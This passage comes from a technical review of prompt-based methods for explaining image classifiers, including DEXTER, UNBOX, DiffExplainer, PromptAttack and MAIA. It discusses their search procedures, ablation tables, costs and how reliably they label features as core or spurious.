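The outcome changes if the same losses come in the opposite order. A word drawn for the first time has only one loss in its history, so averaging can't offset an unusually low one. "Harbour" starts with a loss of 0.3, which is below the reference loss of 1.2, so it becomes the pseudo-label and the reference loss drops to 0.3. A later loss of 2.5 doesn't remove it, because the reference loss changes only when a word beats it. Every other word now has to average less than 0.3 to replace "harbour", while the auxiliary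 loss makes BERT propose "harbour" more often.

An easy fix would be to require several draws before adopting a word, or to test each candidate on a handful of images first. Carnemolla and colleagues don't report how often lucky first draws happen. In one of their runs, for the class "patio", the pseudo-label moved from "head", "book" and "man" through "tree", "window" and "house" to "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". They take this as a sign that the search explores instead of committing early. The run does show that one search got past its first words, but a sequence of improvements is expected because the rule only replaces a pseudo-label with a word that had a lower loss. The search could still stop at a word that is not the best one.

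Prompts with several blanks can also end up with useless words. DEXTER can assign different target units to different blanks, but when the target is a single class, every blank receives the same loss. If an image of "a picture of a dog with snow and paper…" scores well for "dog sled", "paper" gets as much credit as "dog" and "snow". Averaging helps if "paper" later appears in prompts that score worse, but it can still remain in the final prompt. Before treating a word as a finding, one should remove just that word and generate new images.

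Working with real words makes it easier to look for more than one feature. Carnemolla and colleagues run the search several times and ban the words that earlier runs returned. They tried this on a classifier for Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. Four runs for the land bird class gave "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and four for the water bird class gave "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". All eight words describe surroundings instead of birds. Banning a word does not ban near-duplicates, such as "sea" after "seas", so four runs may find fewer than four features.

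### Ablations

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the effects of the auxiliary loss and of the number of words on the robust ResNet-50. They used 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, made up of the 15 in which all five labelled units are spurious and 15 in which all five are core. The table gives the mean activation score, which is the percentage of 100 generated images that the classifier assigns to the target class.

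| Search | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 11.13 | 36.33 | 23.73 |
| One word, with auxiliary loss | 34.00 | 53.86 | 43.93 |
| Several words | 15.53 | 8.13 | 11.83 |
| Several words, with auxiliary loss | 63.00 | 87.86 | 75.43 |

Without the auxiliary loss, optimizing several words instead of one halved the mean score, and lowered it from 36.33 to 8.13 for core classes. A likely reason is that a search that fails to converge leaves nearly random words in the blanks, and six random words change the picture more than one does. With the auxiliary loss, the extra words raised the mean score by 31.5 points.

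The scores vary a lot between classes, with standard deviations of 15 to 45 points, but the effect of the auxiliary loss on longer prompts is large enough that this hardly matters. The table doesn't show how reliable a single search is, because it doesn't separate differences between classes from differences between repeated searches. Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether a finished prompt gives a stable score. For eight classes, they generated three sets of 100 images from the same prompt, and the standard deviation was at most 2.5 points. This tests the noise from image generation, but a new search could still end with different words.

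The one-word search misses good solutions. Ten of the 15 core classes have one-word names, such as "lion", "cello" and "umbrella", and plain prompts with these names score 95.6 on average. A search that found only these ten names and scored zero on the other five classes would average 63.7 over the core classes. DEXTER's one-word search reached 53.86 even with the auxiliary loss. This comparison assumes that each name is a single token in both vocabularies, which is likely for such common words. The word that DEXTER returns therefore activates the class, but it may not be the word that activates it most.

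Carnemolla and colleagues also varied the number of learned vectors in front of the sentence, using eight classes:

| Learned vectors | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.25 | 94.25 | 87.75 |
| 3 | 75.00 | 44.50 | 59.75 |
| 5 | 73.50 | 74.00 | 73.75 |
| 10 | 21.25 | 67.75 | 44.50 |

They attribute the drop to extra vectors enlarging the search space and weakening the classifier's gradient. That may be right, but the scores don't fall steadily, since five vectors did better than three. With four classes in each group, a couple of failed searches could account for much of the pattern. One vector is a reasonable choice on this evidence, but it isn't well established as the best.

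All four searches in the ablation use the classifier's gradient, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the 75.43 depends on that gradient, which makes the method compute-intensive. A search using the auxiliary loss alone would be a useful comparison. Updating the pseudo-labels requires only the value of the loss, and training BERT to predict them doesn't involve the generator or the classifier. The search might work almost as well by trial and error, drawing words, remembering the best ones, and training BERT to propose them and related words more often. If so, DEXTER would not need the classifier's weights.

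### Cost

DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class, nearly all of it spent optimizing the prompt. Generating 100 images and a written report afterwards takes about 15 seconds because it needs no backpropagation.

For one-word explanations, a simple alternative might be to try every token in BERT's vocabulary. At 100 images per 15 seconds, generating ten images for each of the 30,522 tokens would take about 13 hours. The same images would serve all 1,000 ImageNet classes because they don't depend on the target, whereas running one DEXTER search per class would take about a week. The images could also be reused for hidden units and other classifiers. This method would find the best word in the vocabulary, up to the noise from using ten images per word. If this rough estimate is right, gradient search is probably worth the computation mainly for prompts of several words, which have too many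 combinations to try them all.

### Newer prompt optimizers

Most recent work on optimizing readable prompts concerns prompt inversion. The main gradient-based advance is a way to avoid projection. *EDITOR* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) identifies projection as the main weakness of PEZ and similar methods. It reports that the cosine similarity between an optimized vector and its projection often falls to 0.167, where 1 would mean the same direction. In such cases, projection discards most of what the gradient steps achieved.

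EDITOR starts with a caption of the target picture, written by a captioning model. It encodes the caption and adjusts the encoder's output by gradient descent until the generator reproduces the picture from a fixed noise latent. A separate network, trained on pairs of texts and their embeddings, then turns the result back into text, and a correction network revises this text so that its embedding is closer to the optimized one. The final similarity is 0.737, which is only loosely comparable with 0.167 because PEZ projects vectors before the encoder and EDITOR works with vectors after it.

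EDITOR's prompts are much more readable than PEZ's. On pictures from the MS COCO dataset, they had a perplexity of 81, compared with 8,838 for PEZ. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values mean more natural language. Similarity to the target picture rose only from 0.745 with PEZ to 0.796 with EDITOR.

One could replace EDITOR's picture-matching loss with a classifier's loss, averaged over noise latents, and obtain a full sentence instead of a list of words. However, EDITOR depends heavily on starting from a caption of the target picture, and here there would be no target picture. On a set of Flickr photographs, its similarity score was 0.784 when it started from the caption and 0.658 when it started randomly, which is below PEZ's 0.714. A search for "bee" could start from the class name or from a caption of a real bee photograph, but this would favour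 prompts with a bee in them, and the search might never find the flowers.

EDITOR's translation into text would also need checking, because the class score would be measured on images made from the optimized embedding, which the sentence only approximates. A network trained to write natural prompts may produce a plausible sentence even for an embedding that no sentence describes well. One would have to generate new images from the final sentence and measure the class score again. DEXTER avoids this problem because it scores images made from the words themselves.

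Other recent methods find the words without gradients. In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) criticize gradient-based prompts as unstable and hard to read, with examples such as "A tiger !!, gtrth big". They use one model to describe the target picture, CLIP to add keywords for style and lighting, and a language model to combine these into candidate prompts, from which CLIP selects the best. *PromptEvolver* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm in which a model given the target picture combines and mutates whole prompts.

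Liu and colleagues also found that images from the same prompt differed considerably in their similarity to the target, depending on the noise latent. They therefore recover the target's own noise latent, which helps to reproduce that one picture. This would be the wrong fix for explaining a classifier, because a good explanation should hold across many noise latents. But the finding is another reason to judge a word by more than one image, whereas DEXTER uses only one when a word first comes up.

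Giving up gradients doesn't seem to hurt prompt inversion much. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PRISM, a method in which a language model proposes and revises prompts, scored 0.759 on MS COCO, slightly above PEZ and below EDITOR. On DiffusionDB, a collection of images that users generated with their own prompts, it scored 0.822 and beat EDITOR's 0.807. But in prompt inversion the language model can view the target picture and describe it, whereas in explaining a classifier it gets only a score for each attempt.

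## Searching for prompts without gradients

Early searches without gradients chose what to try next using a list that a person had written beforehand, or captions of pictures that had already fooled the classifier. UNBOX instead uses language models to suggest what to try next.

### Filling in a template

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method that searches for circumstances in which a classifier mistakes a known object for something else. It builds prompts by filling a template from a list of attributes. The template for minivans was "[viewpoint] view of [size] [colour] minivan in front of [weather] [background]". With 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds (counting neutral or blank entries), this template gives 18,720 possible prompts.

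To avoid trying them all, they chose a smaller set in which every combination of values from any three slots appears at least once. Each prompt covers only one of the 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations of colour, weather and background, so such a set needs at least 1,170 prompts. Theirs had 1,230. Stable Diffusion made 16 images for each prompt, and the team ranked the prompts by the median score of a wrong class such as "snowplow", a measure that a few botched images hardly change.

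For three of the five classifiers, the prompt that scored highest for "snowplow" described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, classified 25% of the images generated from this prompt as snowplows. ViT-B/16, a transformer, did so for 30% of 1,000 images. Changing any one attribute did not cause the error in ViT-B/16, so a search that varies one attribute at a time would have missed it.

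A newer network, ConvNeXt-B, made the mistake on only 1% of the same images, which suggests that nearly all of them showed minivans. Metzen and colleagues also collected 16 real photographs that matched the prompt. The classifiers mistook six to eight of them for snowplows, and even ConvNeXt-B got six wrong. The team picked the photographs with CLIP and filtered them by hand, so these may be unusually hard cases. Still, ConvNeXt-B's jump from 1% to 6 out of 16 means that an error rate on generated images is a poor estimate of the rate on photographs.

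The words in a high-scoring prompt may also fail to describe its images. The strongest prompt for making the classifier mistake a minivan for a pickup mentioned people in the background, but the images often had no people. Many of the "rear views" in the snowplow case were side views. This matters because Metzen and colleagues suggest that a rear view misleads the classifier by hiding the front, where a snowplow would have its plow.

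They tested PromptAttack on errors they had planted. They used CLIP to build a car and truck classifier that tended to fail on one of 100 combinations of colour, background and car type. With at least 16 images per prompt, PromptAttack ranked the planted combination at or near the top. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better as the image generator than two later versions, in which the car's colour leaked into the background.

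The planted errors were all on the list, however, and a template can't find an attribute that nobody listed. If a classifier reacts to flashing lights on a roof, no combination of size, colour and weather will reveal it, except by accident. Metzen and colleagues add that some groups of pictures, such as those that share a geometric layout, are hard to describe in a prompt. Also, because the template always names the minivan, it can show which minivans the classifier mistakes for snowplows, but not whether the classifier would label an empty snowy road a snowplow too.

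### Captioning the failures

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, did without a list of attributes. Their procedure starts from pictures that happen to fool the classifier:

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. Keep the images that the classifier gets wrong, and group those that look alike and received the same wrong label.
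3. Have a captioning model describe each group.
4. Generate new images from the caption and check whether the error has become more common.
5. Test each sentence of the caption separately and drop adjectives, to find a shorter description that works about as well.

A ResNet-50 classified 0.0014% of the images generated from the plain fly prompt as "bee". Adding "it is on a flower" to the prompt raised this to 0.72%, 497 times the original rate. For crayfish, adding "it is in a net" raised the rate of "chainlink fence" classifications 3,721-fold, to 1.73%. These ratios are large mainly because the errors were rare at first. The team had to generate about 1.4 million plain fly images to collect 20 that were classified as bees.

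The fly result fits the pictures of flowers that DiffExplainer produced for "bee", and also measures the effect. The flower makes the error far more likely, but the classifier still rarely mistakes a visible fly for a bee. The size of the effect depends on the generator, though. Wiles and colleagues used Google's Imagen for the main experiment and repeated it with 30 images per prompt from DALL·E 2. The number of "bee" answers rose from none to nine, where a rate of 0.72% would predict less than one. The two experiments may also have counted errors differently. With 30 real photographs per query from an image search, the number of "bee" answers rose from none to two, which is too few to give a good estimate of the real rate.

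A search that starts from a plain prompt can find only features that the generator produces from that prompt. For Persian cats misclassified as snow leopards, the procedure found "the background is green", with an error rate of 0.0032%. The researchers then manually tried a cat walking in the snow and got 0.016%, five times as high. The generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions snow, so the automatic search was unlikely to find this better description.

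Metzen and colleagues measured this problem on cars. They defined 100 combinations of colour, background and type, and generated 40,000 images with the prompt "An image of a car." At least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the images, as classified by CLIP. When they named the combinations in the prompts, each made up at least 0.5%. Prompting from an explicit list thus covers the listed combinations much better than a generic prompt does, but captioning can find things that are not on any list.

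Captions can also leave out the feature that caused an error. The classifier labelled one image of a crayfish "chainlink fence", and the caption described an orange crayfish with two antennae facing the camera. Wiles and colleagues thought the cause of the error was obvious from the image, but the caption didn't mention it. New images made from that caption would therefore not test the right hypothesis.

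### How UNBOX rewrites a prompt

UNBOX doesn't need a list, the name of the class or a first batch of errors. Carnemolla and colleagues start the search from "a picture of a random object" and repeat the following steps:

1. Generate one image from the current prompt.
2. Read the classifier's probability for the target class, $s_t$.
3. Subtract a running average of earlier scores. The difference is the trend.
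4. Measure how far the score lies below a fixed threshold. This distance is the intensity.
5. Look up a stock sentence for the trend and another for the intensity, and join them.
6. Give the prompt and the stock sentences to a language model (the critic), which suggests changes.
7. Give the prompt and the suggestions to another language model (the rewriter), which returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

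The two quantities are

$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}, \qquad I_t = \max\{0,\ \tau_{\text{high}} - s_t\}$$

where $\tau_{\text{high}}$ is the threshold and the running average follows $\bar{s}_{t-1} = \alpha s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\bar{s}_{t-2}$. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old scores lose their influence. The trend counts as "up" if $T_t$ exceeds a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, "down" if it is below $-\varepsilon$, and "flat" otherwise. UNBOX sorts the intensity into "strong", "moderate" and "micro", which correspond to large, medium and small changes to the prompt. Intensity thus has roughly the role that step size has in gradient descent.

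UNBOX's critic and rewriter follow the pattern of *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the gradient with written criticism from a language model and uses another call to revise the text based on that criticism. *TextGrad*'s critic can read the output that needs improving, such as a wrong answer, but UNBOX's critic gets no image and has to infer what might have gone wrong from the prompt and the scores.

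As an invented example, suppose the target class is "snorkel" and the current prompt is "a dog on a sunny beach". The running average is 0.0015 and the new image scores 0.0040. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and a threshold of 0.01, the calculation is:

- $T_t = 0.0040 - 0.0015 = 0.0025$, which is above the tolerance, so the trend is "up".
- $I_t = 0.01 - 0.0040 = 0.006$, which probably counts as "moderate", because the stock sentence for "strong" refers to scores below 0.001.

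The critic then receives the stock sentences saying that confidence has improved and that the prompt contains something useful, but that it should try another subject or context. The critic might suggest keeping the sea and replacing the dog, and the rewriter might produce "a child swimming in clear shallow water". The feedback doesn't show whether the sea, the sand or the dog raised the score, so this choice is a guess based on the language model's learned associations with beaches.

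The trend can be misleading because it compares a score with an average instead of the previous score. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the swimming child scores 0.0030. The running average is now 0.00275, so the trend is again "up", even though the score has fallen from 0.0040. Noise is probably a bigger problem. Each prompt gets only one image, and two images from the same prompt could easily differ by more than 0.0001. Some of the reported improvements will be due to luck, and the critic can't distinguish them from real ones.

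The threshold of 0.01 is also low. With 1,000 classes, the average probability is 0.001, so a score of 0.01 is ten times the average, but the classifier may still give another class 90%. Above 0.01, the intensity is always zero, which calls for small changes. If the classifier gives "snorkel" a probability of 2% for an ordinary picture of the sea, the search may keep trying similar pictures and never try one of the snorkel itself. One safeguard is to tell the critic to switch to a different subject or setting when the score has not improved for three or more steps.

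### The memory of prompts and words

In early tests, Carnemolla and colleagues found that the search was unstable with the stock sentences alone. It dropped useful ideas, overwrote good changes and went back and forth between prompts, so they gave the critic three kinds of memory. The simplest is a record of the last ten prompts and the criticism of each, which lets the critic avoid suggesting something that has just failed.

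UNBOX also saves every prompt that scores at least 0.01. It splits these prompts into words and discards those with little meaning of their own, such as "the" and "with". It then generates an image from each remaining word alone and records the image's class score. The five highest-scoring words stay in memory, and the critic receives them along with the best prompt. When the search ends, UNBOX returns these words as its explanation.

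DEXTER can leave a useless word such as "paper" in a prompt for "dog sled". UNBOX avoids this by testing words one at a time, so "paper" would have to raise the score by itself. Its list can also include several things that activate the same class. For "dog sled", Carnemolla and colleagues expect huskies, snow, the sled and people in winter clothes to activate the class separately.

Because UNBOX outputs a list of single words, it can't report a combination that works only as a whole. In the minivan experiment, the orange paint, the snowy forest and the rear view had a strong effect together, but none of them misled ViT-B/16 alone. The list would lose this finding even if the search found the right prompt. UNBOX already stores the best prompts, so it could easily return them as well. Another weakness is that UNBOX ranks each word by a single image, so a word with one lucky image can displace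 a better word.

### Set-up and cost

Both agents run on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The images come from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast generator that UNBOX runs with a single denoising step. UNBOX doesn't backpropagate through the generator, so it can use a newer and larger one than DEXTER's Stable Diffusion 1.4 without hitting the memory problem described earlier.

A search ends after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the classifier's top answer is the target class for ten images in a row. These images usually come from ten different prompts, since UNBOX rewrites the prompt each time. The rule for stopping early is quite strict. If each image had a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, a run of ten would take 2,046 steps on average, about twice the limit. At 80%, it would take about 42. Searches that stop early have therefore probably reached prompts that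 work most of the time, but stopping also keeps them from finding other features.

Each step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a full search takes up to about 4.2 hours per class. DEXTER takes about ten minutes. For all 1,000 ImageNet classes, UNBOX could need up to 174 days on the same two processors, although early stopping would shorten this. Carnemolla and colleagues list the amount of computation among the method's main limitations. The running time is manageable for an audit of a few classes.

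The number of queries also matters, because commercial services usually charge for them. Generating ten images for every word in BERT's vocabulary, as suggested in the last section, also works with only probabilities. It would require about 305,000 queries, but the results would serve every class. UNBOX needs up to 1,000 queries per class, plus those for single words, so it would use fewer queries for up to about 300 classes. But testing every word would take less computing time than UNBOX after only three or four full-length searches.

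### Ablation

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ten classes, with and without its memory of the best prompts and words, and with and without the intensity signal. They compared the resulting words with the class name, with keywords from captions of training photographs, and with validation photographs of the class. The table also gives their results for the complete method on 30 classes.

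| Version | Classes | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Trend and intensity | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Trend, intensity and memory | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Complete method, ResNet-50 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Complete method, ViT-B/16 | 30 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

The memory seems to help a great deal. But the scores of about 0.9 are much higher than those on the 30 classes, so they should not be taken as typical of the method. The ten classes may be easier. The scoring may also favour a smaller set. Random words scored 0.03 on the 30 classes, about one in 30, which suggests that the score depends on picking out the right class from the candidates. If the ablation used only its own ten classes as candidates, random words would score about 0.10.

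With ten classes, a rise from 0.50 to 0.90 could mean that the search got four more classes right. Results also vary between runs. On the ResNet-50, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.09 for the match with the class name, even with 30 classes. An improvement on all three measures is unlikely to be pure luck, but its size is uncertain.

The ablation also doesn't show how much the classifier's feedback contributes. To test this, a language model could write 1,000 varied scene descriptions without seeing any scores. The classifier would then score an image generated from each description, and the highest-scoring descriptions would be kept for each class. The same 1,000 images would serve all classes. If this did about as well as UNBOX, then UNBOX's performance would come mostly from the language model's general knowledge of what exists, and very little from the trend and intensity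 signals. This seems like the most useful missing comparison, because it would also show whether the language model tends to settle on scenes it treats as typical.

### What the search found

On the ResNet-50, pictures of water, waves and sea animals often activated "snorkel" even when they contained no snorkel. On ViT-B/16, scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and straight lines frequently activated "horizontal bar", the gymnastics apparatus.

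The evidence for "snorkel" is the most straightforward. The classifier gives that answer for generated pictures that contain no snorkel, so water and the creatures that usually live in it can be enough. Testing it on pictures of snorkels on a table could show whether the water and creatures are also necessary.

For "horizontal bar", Carnemolla and colleagues needed Grad-CAM as well as the search. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap of the regions that raise a class score, and here it often marked the edge of an unrelated object. Without the heatmap, an observer might conclude that the object itself matters. But Grad-CAM needs the classifier's gradients and internal activations, so someone who can only query the classifier could not use it. They would have to guess that the common element is a straight edge and then test pictures of other straight edges.

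For the same class, the tokens that Schwartz and colleagues learned gave a different result, mostly images of athletes in a gym. The two findings don't conflict, because Schwartz and colleagues included the class name in their prompts. UNBOX has no class name to start from, and any scene with a suitable line can score well. The two studies also used different classifiers.

All of these are selected examples. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that low agreement with the class name may reflect a real bias in the classifier instead of a failed search. This is true of "snorkel", where "water" would be a correct finding. Only further tests on the classifier can distinguish between these two causes of a low score.

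### Other searches that use scores

Newer methods give the language model better information than UNBOX does. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota et al., 2026) searches for descriptions of hidden units, which requires access to the units' activations but not to weights or gradients. It first measures how strongly photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes activate a unit, then puts the five best class names and five random ones on a scoreboard. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five images of it, and the unit's mean activation on those images becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the three best entries. The highest-scoring entry overall becomes the unit's description.

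For one unit, the best starting label was "pool table", and the search then found "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly. A scoreboard makes this kind of step easier because the language model can compare several concepts and their scores at once, whereas UNBOX's critic gets a remark about the latest change. Using five images per concept also reduces the noise. A full search uses only about 105 generated images, and the language model, Llama 3.1 8B, is much smaller than UNBOX's.

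However, LINE needs a large set of labelled photographs that resemble the classifier's training data, which gives it an easier start. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that, on average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from predefined vocabularies, so a search through a fixed list could apparently have found the other 75%. For many units, then, a fixed list may be enough, and the language model matters for the rest.

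*Blind Spot Navigation* (2025) describes a similar evolutionary algorithm, in which language models help search for concepts that make large vision-language models fail. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text, so the search looks for wrong answers instead of a high class score.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives the search a different goal, which is to test whether a model relies on a particular attribute. Its agent, SAIA, proposes an attribute, such as a classroom setting for teddy bears. It then writes prompts for one set of pictures showing teddy bears in classrooms, which should score high, and another showing them elsewhere, which should score low. Within each set, everything except the attribute varies. If the scores don't match the prediction, the agent looks for other attributes that could explain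 the difference and starts again, for at most ten rounds.

UNBOX only looks for pictures with high scores, so it can show that water is enough for a high "snorkel" score but not how the score changes when the water is removed. SAIA generates pictures without the attribute as part of its search, which can show that a hypothesis is wrong. However, like PromptAttack, it needs to be given the object in advance. The two approaches could work well together, with UNBOX proposing "water" without being given the class name and a search like SAIA's then comparing snorkels in water with snorkels on dry land.

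## Explaining hidden units as well as classes

A class has a name that an auditor can compare results with. If a search for the class "bee" returns flowers, that is interesting because a flower is not a bee. A hidden unit has no name, so if a search returns flowers for it, nobody can say whether that is surprising.

Hidden units are still worth explaining because they can respond to separate features of a class. DiffExplainer's pictures for the class "dog sled" mixed dogs, snow and trees, but one hidden unit may respond to dogs and another to snow. A separate search for each unit could show this, and the weights in the class logit would show how much each unit counts toward the class.

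### An objective without a ceiling

DiffExplainer and DEXTER explain a class by minimizing $-\log p$, which can't fall below zero, and a hidden unit by maximizing its activation, which has no upper limit. A probability of 0.9 is high for any class, but an activation of 3 may be extreme for one unit and ordinary for another. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) measured units throughout a ResNet-152. On images chosen to match a unit's description, the mean activation was 0.78 in an early block and 7.10 in the last one. To compare units, the paper also divided each activation by the unit's 95th percentile.

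The two objectives also treat unreliable prompts differently. As an invented example, suppose four images from one prompt activate a unit at 12, 0, 0 and 0, and four from another all activate it at 2. The first prompt scores higher, with a mean of 3 against 2, although three of its images don't activate the unit at all. For a class, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a mean loss of about 3.5, while four probabilities of 0.4 give about 0.9, so the steadier prompt scores better. A unit search can therefore select a word that works only occasionally. Ranking the final candidates by median activation would help prevent this and take little extra computation.

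### Units with several meanings

A penultimate unit contributes to many classes. The mountain unit, for example, is a spurious feature for "ski" and a core feature for "volcano". A unit may also respond to unrelated things, such as trains and dogs. A search that maximizes activation will return whichever activates the unit more, so an auditor who sees only trains will not know that the unit also responds to dogs.

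DEXTER bans the words that earlier runs returned, which could help. Carnemolla and colleagues used this method on classes, but it would work the same way on a unit. They also compared it with taking the most frequent words from a single run. When they used the words to sort a dataset's images into subgroups, the separate runs reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.76 on the harder class, compared with at most 0.67 for the single run.

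Repeated searches always return another word, however, so they need a stopping rule. A reasonable one is to stop once the best remaining word activates the unit no more than an ordinary photograph does. It is also hard to tell a second meaning from a new example of the first. Rott Shaham and colleagues mention units that respond to a wheel-and-spoke pattern, which flower petals and bicycle tires share. A search on such a unit might return "flower" and then "bicycle", which look like unrelated meanings. Testing other radial shapes, such as a Ferris wheel or a cut orange, could show that there is only one meaning. Banning more words would not settle this, because "flower" and "bicycle" share a shape that neither word names.

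### DiffExplainer's joint objective

DiffExplainer uses unit searches to label features as core or spurious without human workers. For each class, Pennisi and colleagues take the five units that Salient ImageNet's procedure picks, and optimize a soft prompt for each of them with a combined objective:

$$t^*_{c,i} = \arg\min_t\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\mathrm{CE}\big(\phi(G(t,z)),\, c\big) - \phi_{f_{c,i}}(G(t,z))\right]$$

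Here $c$ is the class and $f_{c,i}$ is the $i$-th of its five units. The cross-entropy term pushes the optimization toward images that the classifier assigns to the class, and the other term pushes it toward images that strongly activate the unit.

The search targets the class as well as the unit because a unit usually serves several classes. Suppose a unit responds to brown fur and contributes to "marmot". A search for the unit alone might return a bear. The next stage of the test checks whether the image contains a marmot. Because it doesn't, the test would wrongly label the fur as spurious. The class term steers the search towards a furry animal that the classifier labels a marmot.

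But the class term can also add an object that the unit doesn't need. For a unit that responds to snow, a picture of skis in snow may satisfy the "ski" objective better than snow alone, and the test would then count snow as a core feature. Pennisi and colleagues expect the object to be absent when a feature is spurious, because they assume that a spurious feature is enough by itself for the classifier to predict the class. Salient ImageNet's weaker definition requires only that the feature lie outside the object, and many such features may raise the class score without being sufficient for the prediction.

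The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of the unit's activations. If the class probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the cross-entropy rises by about 4.5. If the search can increase the activation by more than that, it will do so at the expense of the class. For a unit with small activations, the class term will dominate.

### The automatic core or spurious test

With an optimized prompt for each unit, the test works as follows:

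1. Generate ten images from the prompt, each with different noise.
2. Give the class name to Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects named in a text.
3. Turn the boxes into pixel masks with the segmentation model SAM.
4. Compute the share of each image that the object covers, and average it over the ten images.
5. Label the unit core if the average reaches a threshold $\delta$, and spurious otherwise.

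The share of pixels is a crude measure for small objects. A hockey puck takes up very little of a picture of a rink, so its share is low even if the unit responds to the puck and not to the ice.

Pennisi and colleagues compared the test with the human labels on 90 classes of Salient ImageNet, 15 for each number of spurious units from zero to five. For animate classes, agreement was above 80% when the five units were all core or all spurious. It was also high for the corresponding inanimate classes. Agreement fell to about 50% for classes with one to four spurious units.

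That figure is no better than chance. The 60 mixed classes contain 300 class-unit pairs, of which 15 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 150 are spurious, so a test that labeled every pair "core" would also agree half the time.

Pennisi and colleagues blame the labels. Salient ImageNet's workers judged heatmaps and feature attacks on individual photographs, and a heatmap often covers several things at once, which surely caused some errors. But if the automatic test were always right, half of the labels in the mixed classes would have to be wrong. One wrong label can make a uniform class look mixed, but the test would still agree with the other four labels, or 80% of them.

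The joint objective is another possible explanation. All five searches for a class share the same cross-entropy term, so the object may tend to appear in the results of all five or of none. The test would then mostly detect whether the class as a whole depends on its object. That is enough when all five units have the same label, but it doesn't help tell units apart within a mixed class. This can't be the full explanation, because the test does separate the units of some classes. For "marmot", the two units labeled spurious produced rocks and the three core units produced features of the animal. But this example was selected, and the overall figure suggests that such successes are not typical.

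An experiment on real photographs could decide between the two explanations. For each disputed pair, researchers would cover only the object, then only the background, and measure the unit's activation each time. If the activation drops sharply only when the object is covered, the feature is core. Repeating DiffExplainer's searches without the class term would show how much that term contributes to the disagreement.

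### Resemblance to the highlighted region

To support their view of the labels, Pennisi and colleagues showed 100 master's and PhD students in computer science real photographs with the unit's region highlighted. The students rated from 1 to 5 how closely an explanation image resembled that region. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08 and those from feature attacks averaged 2.40, a statistically significant difference.

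The study shows that DiffExplainer's images are easier to match with the highlighted region, although 3.08 is only about the middle of the scale. It provides little evidence about the disputed labels, because the highlighting comes from the same kind of heatmap that Pennisi and colleagues blame for misleading Salient ImageNet's workers. An image that correctly contradicted the heatmap would have received a low rating.

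The students also judged what the unit images contained. For classes whose five units are all spurious in Salient ImageNet, the images mostly showed context. For classes with only core units, the images most often showed the whole object, with some texture and context. These judgments support the agreement for these two groups without relying on segmentation, but they don't settle the question for classes with both core and spurious units.

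### One word per unit

DEXTER explains a unit with a single word. Carnemolla and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps on the top five penultimate-layer units of 30 Salient ImageNet classes, using the robust ResNet-50. The loss has no class term, unlike DiffExplainer's joint objective, so DEXTER doesn't force the image to show the class.

For "dog sled", the five units that contribute most are all spurious according to Salient ImageNet, and none of DEXTER's separate explanations of them includes a sled. DiffExplainer's pictures of the class also left it out. However, the penultimate layer has 2,043 other units, and some of them may respond to sleds. One could check how much of the logit comes from the top five units on photographs of dog sleds.

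A single word also limits what a prompt can describe about a unit. In the class experiments, one-word prompts scored well below prompts of several words. If a unit responds to coarse grey fur, the best single word may be "wolf", and the picture will contain a whole wolf. For a unit that detects a texture, an abstract pattern may be more accurate than a picture of an object, although Carnemolla and colleagues criticize DiffExplainer's unit images for converging on such patterns.

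UNBOX has no counterpart to this, since it explains output classes only.

### MAIA

The methods so far look for whatever activates a unit most. MAIA, the agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues built at MIT, instead writes prompts as experiments. It runs on GPT-4V, a language model from OpenAI that can also view images, and explains a unit in a loop:

1. Write a short Python program that runs an experiment on the unit.
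2. Look at the resulting images, the unit's activation on each, and the regions responsible.
3. Update a written list of hypotheses.
4. Design another experiment, or stop and return a description and one or more short labels.

MAIA's programs can retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that most activate the unit, generate new images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or edit an image according to an instruction. For a unit that seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a pet and a child wearing bow ties, then replace the tie with a plain shirt. A new instance of GPT-4V can describe the images without being given the current hypotheses. MAIA is also instructed to join unrelated concepts with "OR", so its answer can include several meanings.

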